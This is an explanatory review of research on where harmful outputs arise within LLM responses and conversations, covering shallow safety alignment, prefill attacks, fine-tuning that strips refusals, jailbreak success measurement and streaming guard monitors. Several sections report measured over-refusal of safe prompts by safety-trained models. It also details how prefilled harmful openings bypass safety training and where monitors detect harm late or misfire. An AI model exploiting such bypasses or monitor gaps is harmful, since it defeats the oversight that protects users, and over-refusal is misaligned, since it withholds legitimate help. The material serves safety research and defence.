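# Where in a Conversation Harmful AI Outputs Occur

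## What it means to locate harm in a conversation

Large language models generate text by predicting what comes next from the text so far. Companies train their chat assistants, which are built on these models, to decline certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud, but this training sometimes fails. Most research on these failures measures how often they happen. Fewer studies examine where they happen, such as whether they come near the start of a response or deep inside it, and whether they come in reply to the user's first message or the tenth. The location matters for monitoring conversations because a check that comes too late lets the user read the harmful part first. "Where" has several meanings, so two studies can disagree about it simply because they measured different things.

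### How a chat model writes

A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If x is the user's prompt and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, the model's output at step t is a probability distribution p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁). These probabilities therefore depend on the model's own earlier words as well as the user's. A response that opens with an apology is likely to continue differently from one that opens with "Sure".

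A model usually picks each token partly by chance. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) compared responses in which seven models always took the most probable token with responses sampled randomly at a high "temperature", which gives less probable tokens a better chance. On average, 91.9% of the refusals remained refusals under random sampling. But when the models tried ten times, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, got at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. The same model can respond differently to the same request, so a claim about where a response turned harmful is partly a claim about probabilities.

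Many current models also write a reasoning trace before the final answer, producing both token by token. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the trace adds places where a model can settle on refusing. Without a trace, the model has to refuse or comply at the boundary between prompt and response, because the first tokens are already the answer. With a trace, the model can settle on refusing or complying at the start of the trace, anywhere along it, or at the transition to the answer.

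A turn is one user message and the model's response to it. OpenAI's developer documentation describes each request for text as "independent and stateless", so an application continues a conversation by resending the earlier messages with the new one, or by having OpenAI's servers do so. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*, messages and responses accumulate in the context, which is all the text the model can refer to, and each response becomes part of the input for the next turn. Anthropic's newer models also keep the reasoning from earlier turns in the context. The third response in a conversation therefore depends on the first two much as its own second sentence depends on its first. The largest contexts Anthropic lists hold a million tokens, and a single response can run to 128,000.

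*Beyond Token Positions* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which fill in a response over a series of "denoising" steps instead of writing it from left to right. For these models, "early" can mean an early step or an early position in the text, and the paper's proposed safeguard acts only at early positions during early steps. Everything below concerns models that write from left to right.

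### Refusals, jailbreaks and judges

A refusal is a response that declines the request. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. A judge, which may be a person or another model, decides whether a jailbreak has worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) represents the judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that receive a 1.

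Companies also run guard models, separate models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. An input guard screens the user's request before the main model responds, and an output guard screens the response. Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) explain in *HaloGuard 2.0* why the two can disagree. A request for arson techniques is harmful, but the response may be a refusal or an account of how investigators examine fires. They also describe an innocent question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. An input guard would have nothing to flag in that question. Lenin and colleagues therefore label each response by its own content, never by the prompt.

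### Four positions in one response

Suppose a user asks how door locks work and the model writes ten sentences of 20 tokens each. The harmful part is left out here.

| Sentences | Tokens | Text |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1–60 | Most front doors have a pin-tumbler lock. A row of small pins stops the cylinder from turning. The right key lifts every pin to the correct height. |
| 4 | 61–80 | That is the theory, and the rest of this answer turns to practice. |
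| 5 | 81–100 | There are three steps, and their order matters. |
| 6–8 | 101–160 | [Withheld: instructions for breaking into a house.] |
| 9–10 | 161–200 | Entering a home without permission is a crime. If you have locked yourself out, call a locksmith. |

The **decision point** is the place after which a response is very likely to end up harmful, or very likely not to. Here it could be the end of sentence 4. Nothing harmful has appeared by then, but suppose the model went on to give the break-in instructions in nine of ten restarts from that place, and in only two of ten from one sentence earlier. The **onset** is the first sentence or token at which the text so far is harmful, here sentence 6. The **spread** is the stretch of harmful text, here sentences 6 to 8. The **detection point** is where a given monitor first flags the output. A monitor that needs some evidence before flagging might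 do so at token 130, in the middle of sentence 7.

Each position is measured differently. Researchers find decision points by restarting the model partway through its output. Yamaguchi and colleagues cut reasoning traces after each sentence, had the model complete the text ten times from every cut, and scored the results. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on a family of guard models, describes a similar procedure for labelling training data, with a cut after every token. Several models continue the text from the cut, and a token fails the test if at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial. This test alone marks some harmless text as unsafe, since models may continue an innocent beginning with something harmful. The Qwen3Guard procedure therefore adds a judge model that rates only the text so far, without predicting what follows, and the first token to fail both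 checks becomes the boundary. Text from the decision point up to the onset fails the continuation test but passes the judge's, as sentence 4 would in the lock example.

A decision point can come before the first word of the response. Howard and colleagues took the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt and fitted a simple classifier to predict whether the most probable response would be a refusal. On all seven models, the classifier ranked a refused prompt above an answered one more than 99% of the time. However, it predicts refusal rather than harm, and only for the most probable response. In the same paper's repeated samples, some prompts whose most probable response was a refusal also got responses that did not refuse.

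Lenin and colleagues define the onset more precisely than by sentence, as the first character of the earliest passage that makes the response unsafe under the relevant policy. A response that refuses and then gives the procedure anyway is still unsafe, and its onset is where the procedure begins. Models do produce such responses. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) sorted 933 unsafe responses into four patterns, one of which was "refusal-then-provide".

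The spread is the hardest of the four to determine because it depends on the labelling rule. Both Lenin and colleagues and the Qwen3Guard procedure treat everything after the onset as unsafe, which in the lock example includes the closing advice to call a locksmith. By that rule, half of the response is harmful, while counting only the instructions gives 30%. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) compares several ways of labelling individual words. In one, a language model deletes tokens until the response is harmless, and the deleted tokens are labelled harmful. The rule that worked best for training the paper's monitor was cruder. It marks the content words of a harmful response and skips function words such as "the" and "of". A rule can help train a monitor without locating the harm accurately.

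The point at which a monitor flags a response depends on the monitor as well as the text. In *TRACE*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared their streaming monitor, which judges a response while the model is still writing it, with an earlier monitor called Kelp. On one test set, the median first flag came 17.0% of the way through the response for their monitor and 10.8% for Kelp, though their monitor caught slightly more of the harmful responses. They had trained it only on verdicts about whole responses, and they caution that the point where its risk score crosses the threshold does not establish where harmful content begins.

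A guard can also flag a response before the onset of harm because it is judging the prompt instead of the response. Lenin and colleagues built pairs of responses to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, so that a guard could tell them apart only by the response. The first version of their guard handled 13.9% of the pairs correctly. It had learned to judge the prompt, and it tended to fire at or near the first token whether the model was refusing, teaching or doing harm. A very early detection point in a published result may therefore mean that the guard predicted the harm, or that it was reacting to the prompt.

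### What attack success rate leaves out

The judge in an attack study typically gives one verdict on the finished response, so the score doesn't show at which of the four positions the harm occurred. A response that was harmful from its first sentence and one that turned harmful in its last both count as 1, as would the lock example.

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) show that attacks with similar success rates can produce different patterns of compliance and refusal as a model writes. They ran three kinds of attack on four models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination, and recorded at every step how far the model's token scores favoured words of compliance over words of refusal. One attack on a Llama model succeeded 55.0% of the time, and a different attack on a Mistral model 56.7%. On the paper's scale for comparing models, the two had almost the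 same balance before the first token, but their averages during writing were far apart. Park and colleagues distinguish three patterns that can lead to the same verdict: signs of refusal appear briefly and fade, appear too late to matter, or never appear. A monitor that stops a response at the first sign of refusal would not be triggered in the last case.

The score also depends on the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one method counted as successful on a request if at least one of 392 responses was harmful, while the other method got only one response per request. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. A long conversation also gives an attacker many tries, so comparisons between early and late turns need to account for the number of tries.

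The judge's errors also distort the measured rate. If a share α of responses is truly harmful, and the judge flags a share TPR of the harmful ones and a share FPR of the harmless ones, the expected measured rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α). Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both have α = 0.5 and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. Because the judge's true and false positive rates differ between the systems, one shows an attack success rate of 0.46 and the other 0.60. They also cite a finding that measured rates fall as responses get longer, and they think it plausible that judges' error rates vary with length. That would affect measurements of where harm occurs, since a judge that overlooks harm late in a long response would make late harm look rarer than it is.

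### Tokens, fractions and turns

Researchers report positions in three units, which do not convert into one another. In the lock example, the harmful text begins after 100 tokens, halfway through the response. If the model had added 800 tokens of home security advice at the end, the harm would still begin after 100 tokens, but only a tenth of the way through. Token counts suit questions about the opening words of a response and about how much text a user has seen before a monitor reacts. Fractions make long and short responses comparable, but they cannot be calculated until the response is complete, so a live monitor can count tokens but cannot measure how far through the response it is.

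Counting position in turns is coarser than counting it in tokens, and it measures where harm occurs in the conversation rather than within a response. If a model gives four harmless responses and its fifth is harmful from the first token, the harm is late in the conversation but at the start of the response. A report that harm comes "early" or "late" is therefore unclear unless it specifies the unit.

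### Settled at the start, or late to emerge

One of two competing expectations in this field is that harm is settled at the start of a response. It is based on the idea of shallow safety alignment, which is that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens. Measurements by Park and colleagues lend this some support. The balance between compliance and refusal over the first five tokens ranked a successful attack above a failed one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the first training set of Lenin and colleagues, 141,599 of the 144,721 unsafe responses, or almost 98%, were harmful from the first token. But part of that set came from models with weakened safety training, which tend to start answering immediately, so the figure cannot be generalized to ordinary assistants.

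The other expectation is that harm emerges late, after an innocent opening. Lenin and colleagues describe conversations that escalate slowly and role-play that drifts, and they built a second training set in which about half of the unsafe responses begin with safe text. They chose that share to correct their guard, so it is not evidence of how often such responses occur.

Both expectations can be right about the same response if one concerns the decision point and the other the onset. In the lock example, the outcome was likely before any harmful word appeared. The expectations lead to different predictions about what happens when researchers cut a harmful response after its first few tokens and let the model finish it again. If harm is settled at the start, nearly all of the new versions should be harmful too, but if it emerges late, most should be harmless unless the cut comes close to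 the onset. For whole conversations, the corresponding question is whether most of the harm occurs in the first turn.

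## How the first words of a response decide whether it is safe

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) named shallow safety alignment and provided much of the evidence for it in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with aligned versions of the same models, whose further training included learning to refuse harmful requests. Alignment is shallow if this further training barely changes the model's predictions after the first few tokens of a response.

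Two aligned models opened nearly all their responses to 330 harmful instructions with stock phrases. Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and a version of Google's Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, saw the same pattern with 50 harmful requests from another test set. Every refusal by the Llama model began with the token "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill". A model that refuses this way may have learned little more than how to begin a refusal.

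### How far safety training reaches into a response

To see how deep the changes go, Qi and colleagues compared aligned and base models token by token. At each position k, both models receive the request x and the same first k − 1 tokens of a response. Each then assigns a probability to every token v that could come next. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ:

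Dₖ = Σᵥ p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) × log [p_aligned(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁) / p_base(v | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)]

The divergence is zero if the models give every token the same probability, and it is large where the aligned model gives a high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer. If the aligned model gives the refusal token a probability of 0.98 and the base model gives it 0.10, the divergence is about 2.16 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, it is about 0.005.

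Qi and colleagues took the response text from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused and had given harmful answers to the 330 instructions. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence between the aligned and base models was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. An aligned model that is already partway through a harmful answer therefore predicts the next token much as the base model would.

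This measurement shows where training had an effect, not where harmful text appears. Divergence is high at the second token if the aligned model would have written something else there, even when the token is as innocent as "here", and it can be low at the hundredth token even when that token is part of a dangerous instruction.

Shallow training can still make a model look safe. The probability of a whole harmful response is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, where training cuts the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The product is 0, so the model never writes the harmful response on its own, but nothing prevents it from completing one that has already begun.

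### What happens when the opening changes

A prefill is text placed at the start of a response for the model to continue. Qi and colleagues used prefills to test whether the opening words affect the outcome. They first gave refusal openings to base models, which had no safety training. Without a prefill, the Llama-2-7B base model produced harmful responses to 68.6% of the 330 instructions. With the opening "I apologize, but I cannot", it did so for 2.1%. The rate for the Gemma base model fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Shorter openings worked less well, and with "I apologize" alone, the Llama model's rate was 14.4%. The refusal openings made the base models look aligned, presumably because the models had learned from ordinary text that an explanation tends to follow an apology.

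In the reverse experiment, starting the aligned Llama model's responses with the first tokens of the harmful answers raised the share of harmful responses from near zero to over 50%. The last column below gives the results for a version of the model with additional training.

| Harmful tokens at the start | Harmful responses, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Harmful responses after training on mid-response refusals |
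|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

This is close to the test proposed at the end of the previous section, and the result falls between the two predictions. Fewer than half of the completions were harmful after a five-token prefill, and 43% were still not harmful after 40 tokens. But the first five tokens had far more effect than the next 35. The 57.0% harmful rate after 40 tokens is not far below the base model's 68.6% without a prefill, so a short opening undid most of what safety training had achieved for this model.

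Another model wrote the openings, which is one reason for caution. Llama-2-7B-Chat would rarely have produced them itself, and a model might treat text it didn't write differently from its own. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether eight models can detect, when asked afterwards, that someone inserted text into their earlier responses. A model that can detect this might refuse more often in a prefill experiment than it would after writing the same words itself.

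In a separate experiment without prefills, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 100 harmful examples, which raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 88.9%. When they repeated the training with a penalty that strongly restricted changes to the first five tokens and weakly restricted changes to later ones, the rate rose only to 4.6%. This is consistent with the model's safety depending mostly on the first few tokens of its response.

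### Why training concentrates on the first tokens

Qi and colleagues trace shallow alignment partly to the training material. People who write example refusals put the refusal first, and hardly anyone would write a response that begins with dangerous instructions and then declines to continue. Later training stages reward or penalise the model's own responses. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one. Gu and colleagues add that these later stages usually penalise departures from the original model's predictions, which favours changing as few tokens as possible.

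Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that training would concentrate on the first tokens even when the model learns from complete refusals. They attribute this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model that predicts one token at a time to continue in the direction the text has already taken.

Training adjusts the model's weights to make the example text more probable, and the gradient gives the direction and strength of each adjustment. The standard loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is p − 1, so a correct token with a probability of 0.01 produces a signal of size 0.99, and one with a probability of 0.99 produces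 a signal of size 0.01. A base model gives "I cannot fulfill" a low probability after a harmful request, so those tokens produce strong signals. Once those words are present, the model already gives the rest of the refusal a high probability, so the remaining tokens produce weak signals.

Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem, which runs as follows:

1. Assume that after some position t_c, the base model gives every correct next token a probability above 1 − ε, where ε is small. This must hold for refusals and for harmful responses.
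2. When one token is that probable, changing the scores hardly changes the probabilities. If A is the matrix of derivatives of the probabilities with respect to the scores, the sum of its squared entries is less than 2ε.
3. If C is an upper limit on how strongly the scores respond to the weights, the gradient of the probabilities at each late position is smaller than C√(2ε). Late tokens therefore contribute little to the adjustment.
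4. The adjustment in turn hardly affects the late probabilities. The assumption still holds at the next training step with a slightly larger ε, and the argument repeats for a limited number of steps.

The result applies to both training on example refusals and training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It also explains the prefill results, since the base model's tendency to continue a harmful text remains after the training.

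The first step is the weak point. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities in two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful response. The average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, as the theory predicts, but it levelled off at around 0.5 instead of approaching 1. The limit in the second step is 0.02 when ε = 0.01, but it rises to 1 when ε = 0.5. Every possible set of probabilities satisfies a limit of 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the measured values. The limit on the total contribution of late tokens also grows with their number, which is a problem for refusals hundreds of tokens long.

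Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements support only a "soft" version of the assumption. They note that 0.5 is high for an exact token in ordinary prose, where many wordings could express the same thought. The average may also combine many near-certain tokens with a few surprising ones. The measurements make it plausible that early tokens receive stronger training signals than late ones, but it is unclear how much of the observed shallowness this explains. The pattern may not be specific to safety. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025), which offers an earlier explanation, cites evidence that fine-tuning changes early token positions more than later ones.

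Lyu and colleagues also found that a response that began as a refusal could still turn harmful later.

### Longer openings and newer models

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, extended the prefill experiments from 40 tokens to as many as 2,500. They took long harmful responses from a GPT model they had trained to comply, used the openings as prefills for other models, and searched the next 50 tokens for words of refusal. On one set of harmful requests, refusal rates fell from almost 100% without a prefill to below 10% after 25 tokens, including for gpt-oss, a family of OpenAI models whose weights anyone can download. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, and its refusal rate approached 0–15% with longer prefills.

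These figures somewhat overstate the harm if read as attack success rates, because a continuation without words of refusal may still be vague or useless. Qi and colleagues instead had a judge rate the content. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) found that the latest open-weight models were still susceptible to prefill attacks and that larger models were not generally more robust.

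Training a model to refuse partway through a harmful response helps, as the last column of the table above shows. Qi and colleagues produced the model in that column by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. In half of the training cases the refusal came after 1 to 100 harmful tokens, and in the other half it came at the start. The model's general usefulness fell only slightly, with its win rate in a standard comparison dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%.

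Zhang and colleagues found that the protection weakens beyond the trained range. After 500 harmful tokens, a version of Gemma with this kind of training refused 47.0% to 61.3% of the time across four sets of requests, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. Further training on harmless instructions also weakened the protection. After 50 steps, the refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens fell from 90% to 10%.

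Zhang and colleagues obtained better results by making the models reassess their text. In a chat model's input, special markers show where the assistant's turn begins. They inserted these markers in the middle of a harmful response and let the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contained a refusal, the system stopped the response. Otherwise, it discarded them and resumed the original text. With this check, Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time even after 500 harmful tokens, and Gemma refused between 79.2% and 93.6% of the time. Models with weaker safety training benefited less.

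The recovery fits the idea of shallow alignment well, because the markers put the model back in the position where refusals normally begin, now with the harmful text in its context. It also shows that even after a decision point, a response that would very likely end up harmful if the model continued can become very likely to end in a refusal if something interrupts it.

The models' internal states support the same conclusion. Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless responses using these states. Just after the prompt, the two kinds were hard to separate. As the response grew, they became easier to separate at the inserted markers but harder to separate at the last token the model itself had written. Classifiers using the states at the markers were more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples.

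That accuracy may partly reflect how the researchers built the dataset. The harmful examples came from the retrained GPT model and the harmless ones from other collections, so a classifier could have learned to recognise the source rather than the harm. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a classifier reading the markers also worked in separate tests where the target models wrote their own responses to jailbreak prompts. On one set of requests, it reduced the average attack success rate on Gemma from 76.5% to 2.0%.

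### Position in the text and order of writing

In a model that writes from left to right, the first tokens of a response are also the first ones generated, so their influence could come from either their position or the order of generation. Diffusion language models make it possible to separate the two. *Beyond Token Positions* fixes a short phrase before the model generates anything else and varies the phrase's position in a 128-token response. The study used two aligned models, LLaDA and Dream, and their base versions. The table gives the share of harmful responses.

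| Position of the phrase | Aligned LLaDA, phrase of agreement | Aligned Dream, phrase of agreement | Base LLaDA, phrase of refusal | Base Dream, phrase of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| At the start | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% of the way through | 71.9% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
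| 75% | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

The phrase always came first in the order of writing, so differences between the rows below the first reflect its position. A phrase at the start had by far the largest effect, but in LLaDA, a phrase of agreement three quarters of the way through still raised the harmful share from 1.3% to 29.7%. In Dream, the effect had nearly vanished by the middle of the response.

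A second experiment varied the timing. Whenever "sorry" or "can't" was the model's top choice for some position at a chosen step, the researchers fixed the word there. Doing this in the earliest steps made the base models safer, but it made little difference after about the eighth step. Words written early therefore have an influence apart from their position, and being at the front of the text adds to it. The results do not transfer directly to ordinary chat models, because a diffusion model can take account of a phrase in the middle while it is still writing the beginning, and a left-to-right model cannot.

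### Refusals that do not come first

The early decision results at least partly from how developers train their models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learns to assess the conversation before writing a token that records its decision. The researchers compared this model with an unaligned one that had learned the same format. The KL divergence between the two was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token and then faded. So the effect of safety training had moved to where the format called for a decision.

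*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) moved the statement of refusal to the end of the training responses. Models trained this way complied with only 2% to 4% of harmful requests, so a response can evidently be safe without opening with a standard refusal. However, the models also failed to comply with 39% to 46% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive refusal.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, is similarly cautious about the wider claim that training after the base stage changes behaviour more than underlying knowledge. It finds the evidence compatible with this claim in selected models and settings. The most detailed token-by-token measurements come from Llama-2 and Gemma, which are now old models, and outside researchers cannot calculate the same divergences for closed models.

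### When the response begins with reasoning

A reasoning model's first tokens belong to its reasoning trace, and the answer may follow hundreds or thousands of tokens later. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) looked for the point where the safety of the answer is decided in four open-weight models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. For each prompt, they generated eight traces, cut each trace at several points, and had the model write eight final answers from each cut.

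If q is the share of those answers that refuse, 4q(1 − q) measures how undecided the outcome still is. It equals 1 when refusals and compliant answers are equally common and 0 when all the answers refuse or all comply. At the first cut, 20% of the way through the trace, the average was already below 0.2 in every model. If every trace had a value of 0.2, about 95% of the answers for each trace would agree.

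Much of the apparent deliberation after that point had little effect. Ri and colleagues identified places where the sentences in a trace switched from leaning towards refusing to leaning towards complying, or the reverse. In about 74% of these switches, at least 95% of the final answers sampled just before the switch already agreed. Turning off the reasoning left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt.

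The 20% mark is only the earliest cut they tested, so the decision may come sooner. Many prompts are also clearly harmful or clearly harmless, which leaves the model little to decide. Ri and colleagues could predict the outcome fairly well from the model's internal state at the first token of the trace, using a signal that emerged near the end of the prompt. The opening words may therefore mostly reflect a decision already present in the model's internal state.

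A small study of a medical model suggests that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. *What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found that signs of safety concern appeared while the model was reading for 11 of 14 requests it went on to refuse, and for none of 20 harmless ones. Signs of an explicit refusal appeared during reading for only five of the 14, but for all 14 once the model was writing. In six other cases, the same concerns appeared but no refusal formed, and the model complied.

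Changing the first token of a model's reasoning can make its response safer. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied smaller reasoning models derived from DeepSeek-R1. When a model received a harmful request, the internal signal associated with refusal dropped sharply at the first token of the reasoning. Forcing that token to be a safety-related word such as "Safety" cut harmful responses from 37.4% to 4.5% in one model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in another. Forcing an eight-token phrase worked no better than the single word.

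Yang and colleagues also trained an artificial token to make the models safer. At the start of the response, it reduced the first model's harmful share to 2.2%, but a token trained the same way for the start of the prompt left it at 41.9%. The intervention also increased errors on a test of excessive refusal, from 5.2% to 11.6% in the first model and from 13.2% to 37.2% in the other.

When nobody replaced the first word, these models opened the great majority of their responses with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", including responses that ended in a refusal. Ri and colleagues likewise found that the first word alone predicted the outcome barely better than chance. The first word a model generates can therefore be a poor predictor of the outcome even if replacing that word has a strong effect.

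In some reasoning models, the tendency to refuse seems to drop much later. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) estimated how strongly models leaned towards refusing throughout the reasoning trace. In poorly aligned models, this tendency fell abruptly at the end of the reasoning, just before the answer, and cutting the reasoning short led to more refusals. Better-aligned models, including Phi and Qwen3, showed little or no drop. These are two of the families in which Ri and colleagues found early decisions, so differences between the models may explain the different results. In a model with weak safety training, a trace that still leans towards refusing 90% of the way through may be a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

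## Where harmful text lies within a response and its reasoning

The opening of a response can make harm very likely without containing anything harmful itself, so researchers have to label individual sentences or words to find where the harmful text lies. The most direct count comes from FineHarm, the dataset behind *From Judgment to Interference*. In its 12,677 harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46.0% of the sentences and 32.8% of the words are labeled harmful.

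The average response in this group has 21 sentences, nearly ten of them harmful. The harmful words are spread roughly evenly throughout the responses. Another 160 harmful responses answer harmless prompts, and 40.0% of their sentences are harmful. By this count, more than half of the sentences in both groups are harmless.

### How FineHarm located the harm

The researchers produced the labels in four steps:

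1. They took 8,338 harmful and 29,564 harmless responses from WildGuard, an existing safety dataset. They then had an "uncensored" Llama model, one altered so that it no longer refuses, write more responses. Three moderation tools voted on which of these were harmful, which brought the harmful total to 14,064.
2. A language model split every response into sentences and labelled each sentence harmful or harmless.
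3. The researchers discarded responses whose sentence labels contradicted the overall label. A harmful response needed at least one harmful sentence, and a harmless response could have none.
4. Within each harmful sentence, they labelled the content words as harmful and the function words as harmless.

The share of harmful words is much lower than the share of harmful sentences because the fourth step does not count function words as harmful. If harmful sentences are as long as the others, they contain about 46% of all words, including function words. The word labels add little information about location, since every content word in a harmful sentence gets the same label.

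The sentence labels depend on how strict the labelling model was. Its instructions were to identify "the most harmful and sensitive sentences", and a sentence can be sensitive without being harmful. One example in the instructions labels a sentence harmful when it only announces harmful steps. The third step provides a rough check, since it kept only 16,245 of the 29,564 harmless responses. If contradictory labels explain all the losses, the model found a harmful sentence in 45% of the responses labelled harmless overall. Some of those overall labels may have been wrong, but a rate that high suggests that the model labelled sentences harmful too readily. If so, the true share of harmful sentences is below 46.0%.

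Discarding responses also directly raised the share of harmful sentences. The third step removed 1,227 harmful responses, apparently because the model found no harmful sentences in them. If they were of average length, including them would lower the share to about 42%.

The uncensored model wrote about 41% of the harmful responses before this filtering. A model that never refuses may be less likely to start with warnings or break off partway, so its responses could have more harmful text near the start than an ordinary assistant's. The published figures do not separate the two sources.

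The researchers had also tried to locate harm by comparing an aligned model with its uncensored counterpart. They gave both models the same harmful response and marked the tokens to which the two assigned very different probabilities. They read the results and judged the labels unreasonable, which fits the earlier point that such differences need not show where the harmful text is.

### What an even spread leaves open

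Even if harmful text is spread evenly on average across thousands of responses, it may not be spread evenly within each one. The average would be the same if every response mixed harmful and harmless sentences throughout, or if half the responses were harmful only in their first half and the other half only in their second.

*From Judgment to Interference* prints examples that differ in where the harm lies. One is a hateful speech with harmful passages throughout. Another answers a prompt with four tasks: sorting numbers, writing a poem, breaking into someone's email account and suggesting a breakfast. Only the answer to the third task is harmful, and it has a disclaimer before and after it. A monitor that read only the beginning or only the end of this response would miss the harm.

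The spread also does not determine the onset, because harmful sentences can be evenly spread and still begin very early. If each sentence had an independent 46% chance of being harmful, the onset would fall within the first two sentences in 71% of responses (1 − 0.54²) and within the first five in 95%. These figures are not estimates of actual onsets, because real harmful sentences probably occur in clusters, as in the email example.

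This also helps reconcile FineHarm with Lenin and colleagues' first training set, in which almost all the unsafe responses were harmful from the first token. Their rule treats everything after the onset of harm as unsafe. If a response starts with a harmful sentence and then alternates between harmless and harmful ones, all of it is unsafe by their rule, but only about half is harmful by FineHarm's.

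### Labelling the onset

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* places the onset at the first token to fail both tests introduced earlier, the share of unsafe continuations and a judge's view of the text so far. The Qwen team set the threshold for unsafe continuations at 85% because that value agreed well with human labels in pilot experiments. The judge keeps the onset from being placed in harmless text that leads to harm, such as the fourth sentence of the lock example.

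Using the judge alone would cause a different problem, because nothing would correct its false alarms. It might, for example, mistake the second sentence of that example, on how the pins hold the cylinder, for advice to burglars. The continuation test would overrule this verdict, since at most a few continuations from that point would be harmful, far below 85%. Catching such false alarms is the test's main use, because a prefix that really is harmful should fail it almost every time, as the guard model rates each continuation together with the text before it.

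This protection makes the estimated onset more likely to be too late than too early. Both tests have to be wrong at the same token to place it too early, but one missed detection is enough to place it too late. The tests are also not fully independent, since Qwen models perform both ratings and may make the same mistakes.

Human labels avoid some of these problems. Because people often disagree about individual tokens, the Qwen team asked annotators to mark the first sentence in which a response became unsafe or controversial. After removing samples with inconsistent labels, the team had 813 with only a final answer and 569 with both a reasoning trace and an answer.

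The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* uses these samples to measure how quickly a monitor reacts and does not give the distribution of the onsets. The team released its test data, so other researchers could work out the distribution, but it would not represent ordinary use. The team drew the samples from public safety datasets and its own collection, then removed inconsistent cases, which favours responses with an obvious onset. For its guard's training data, the team had base models write unsafe responses because aligned models rarely do.

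### Safe openings and late refusals

A harmful response can look cautious at first. *From Judgment to Interference* describes a response that first explains that poaching is illegal and damages local communities, then, after the word "However," gives instructions for people determined to do it anyway. A reader who stopped before that word would probably mistake the response for a refusal.

It is hard to say how often this happens in ordinary use, because the share in a labelled collection depends on how researchers assembled it. For that reason, the share is about 2% in one of Lenin and colleagues' training sets and about half in the other, and neither figure shows what a deployed assistant does when its safety training fails.

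There are better figures for the reverse pattern, in which a response opens as if the model will comply and then declines. Howard and colleagues examined 8,512 refusals from seven models, each set to always choose the most probable next token. Their software recognised most refusals by stock openings such as "I'm sorry". Two Claude models labelled the 766 refusals that at least one version of the software had missed, and one researcher settled the disagreements.

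Only 31 refusals, or 0.36% of the total, began by agreeing and later declined explicitly. The model typically declined after about 22 tokens (the median), and only one response took more than 64 tokens to do so. In 29 cases, the model declined before providing any of the requested content, typically right after offering to help. In the other two, it first provided part of what the user wanted. All but one of the 31 came from Llama-3.1-8B and two small versions of Google's Gemma 4.

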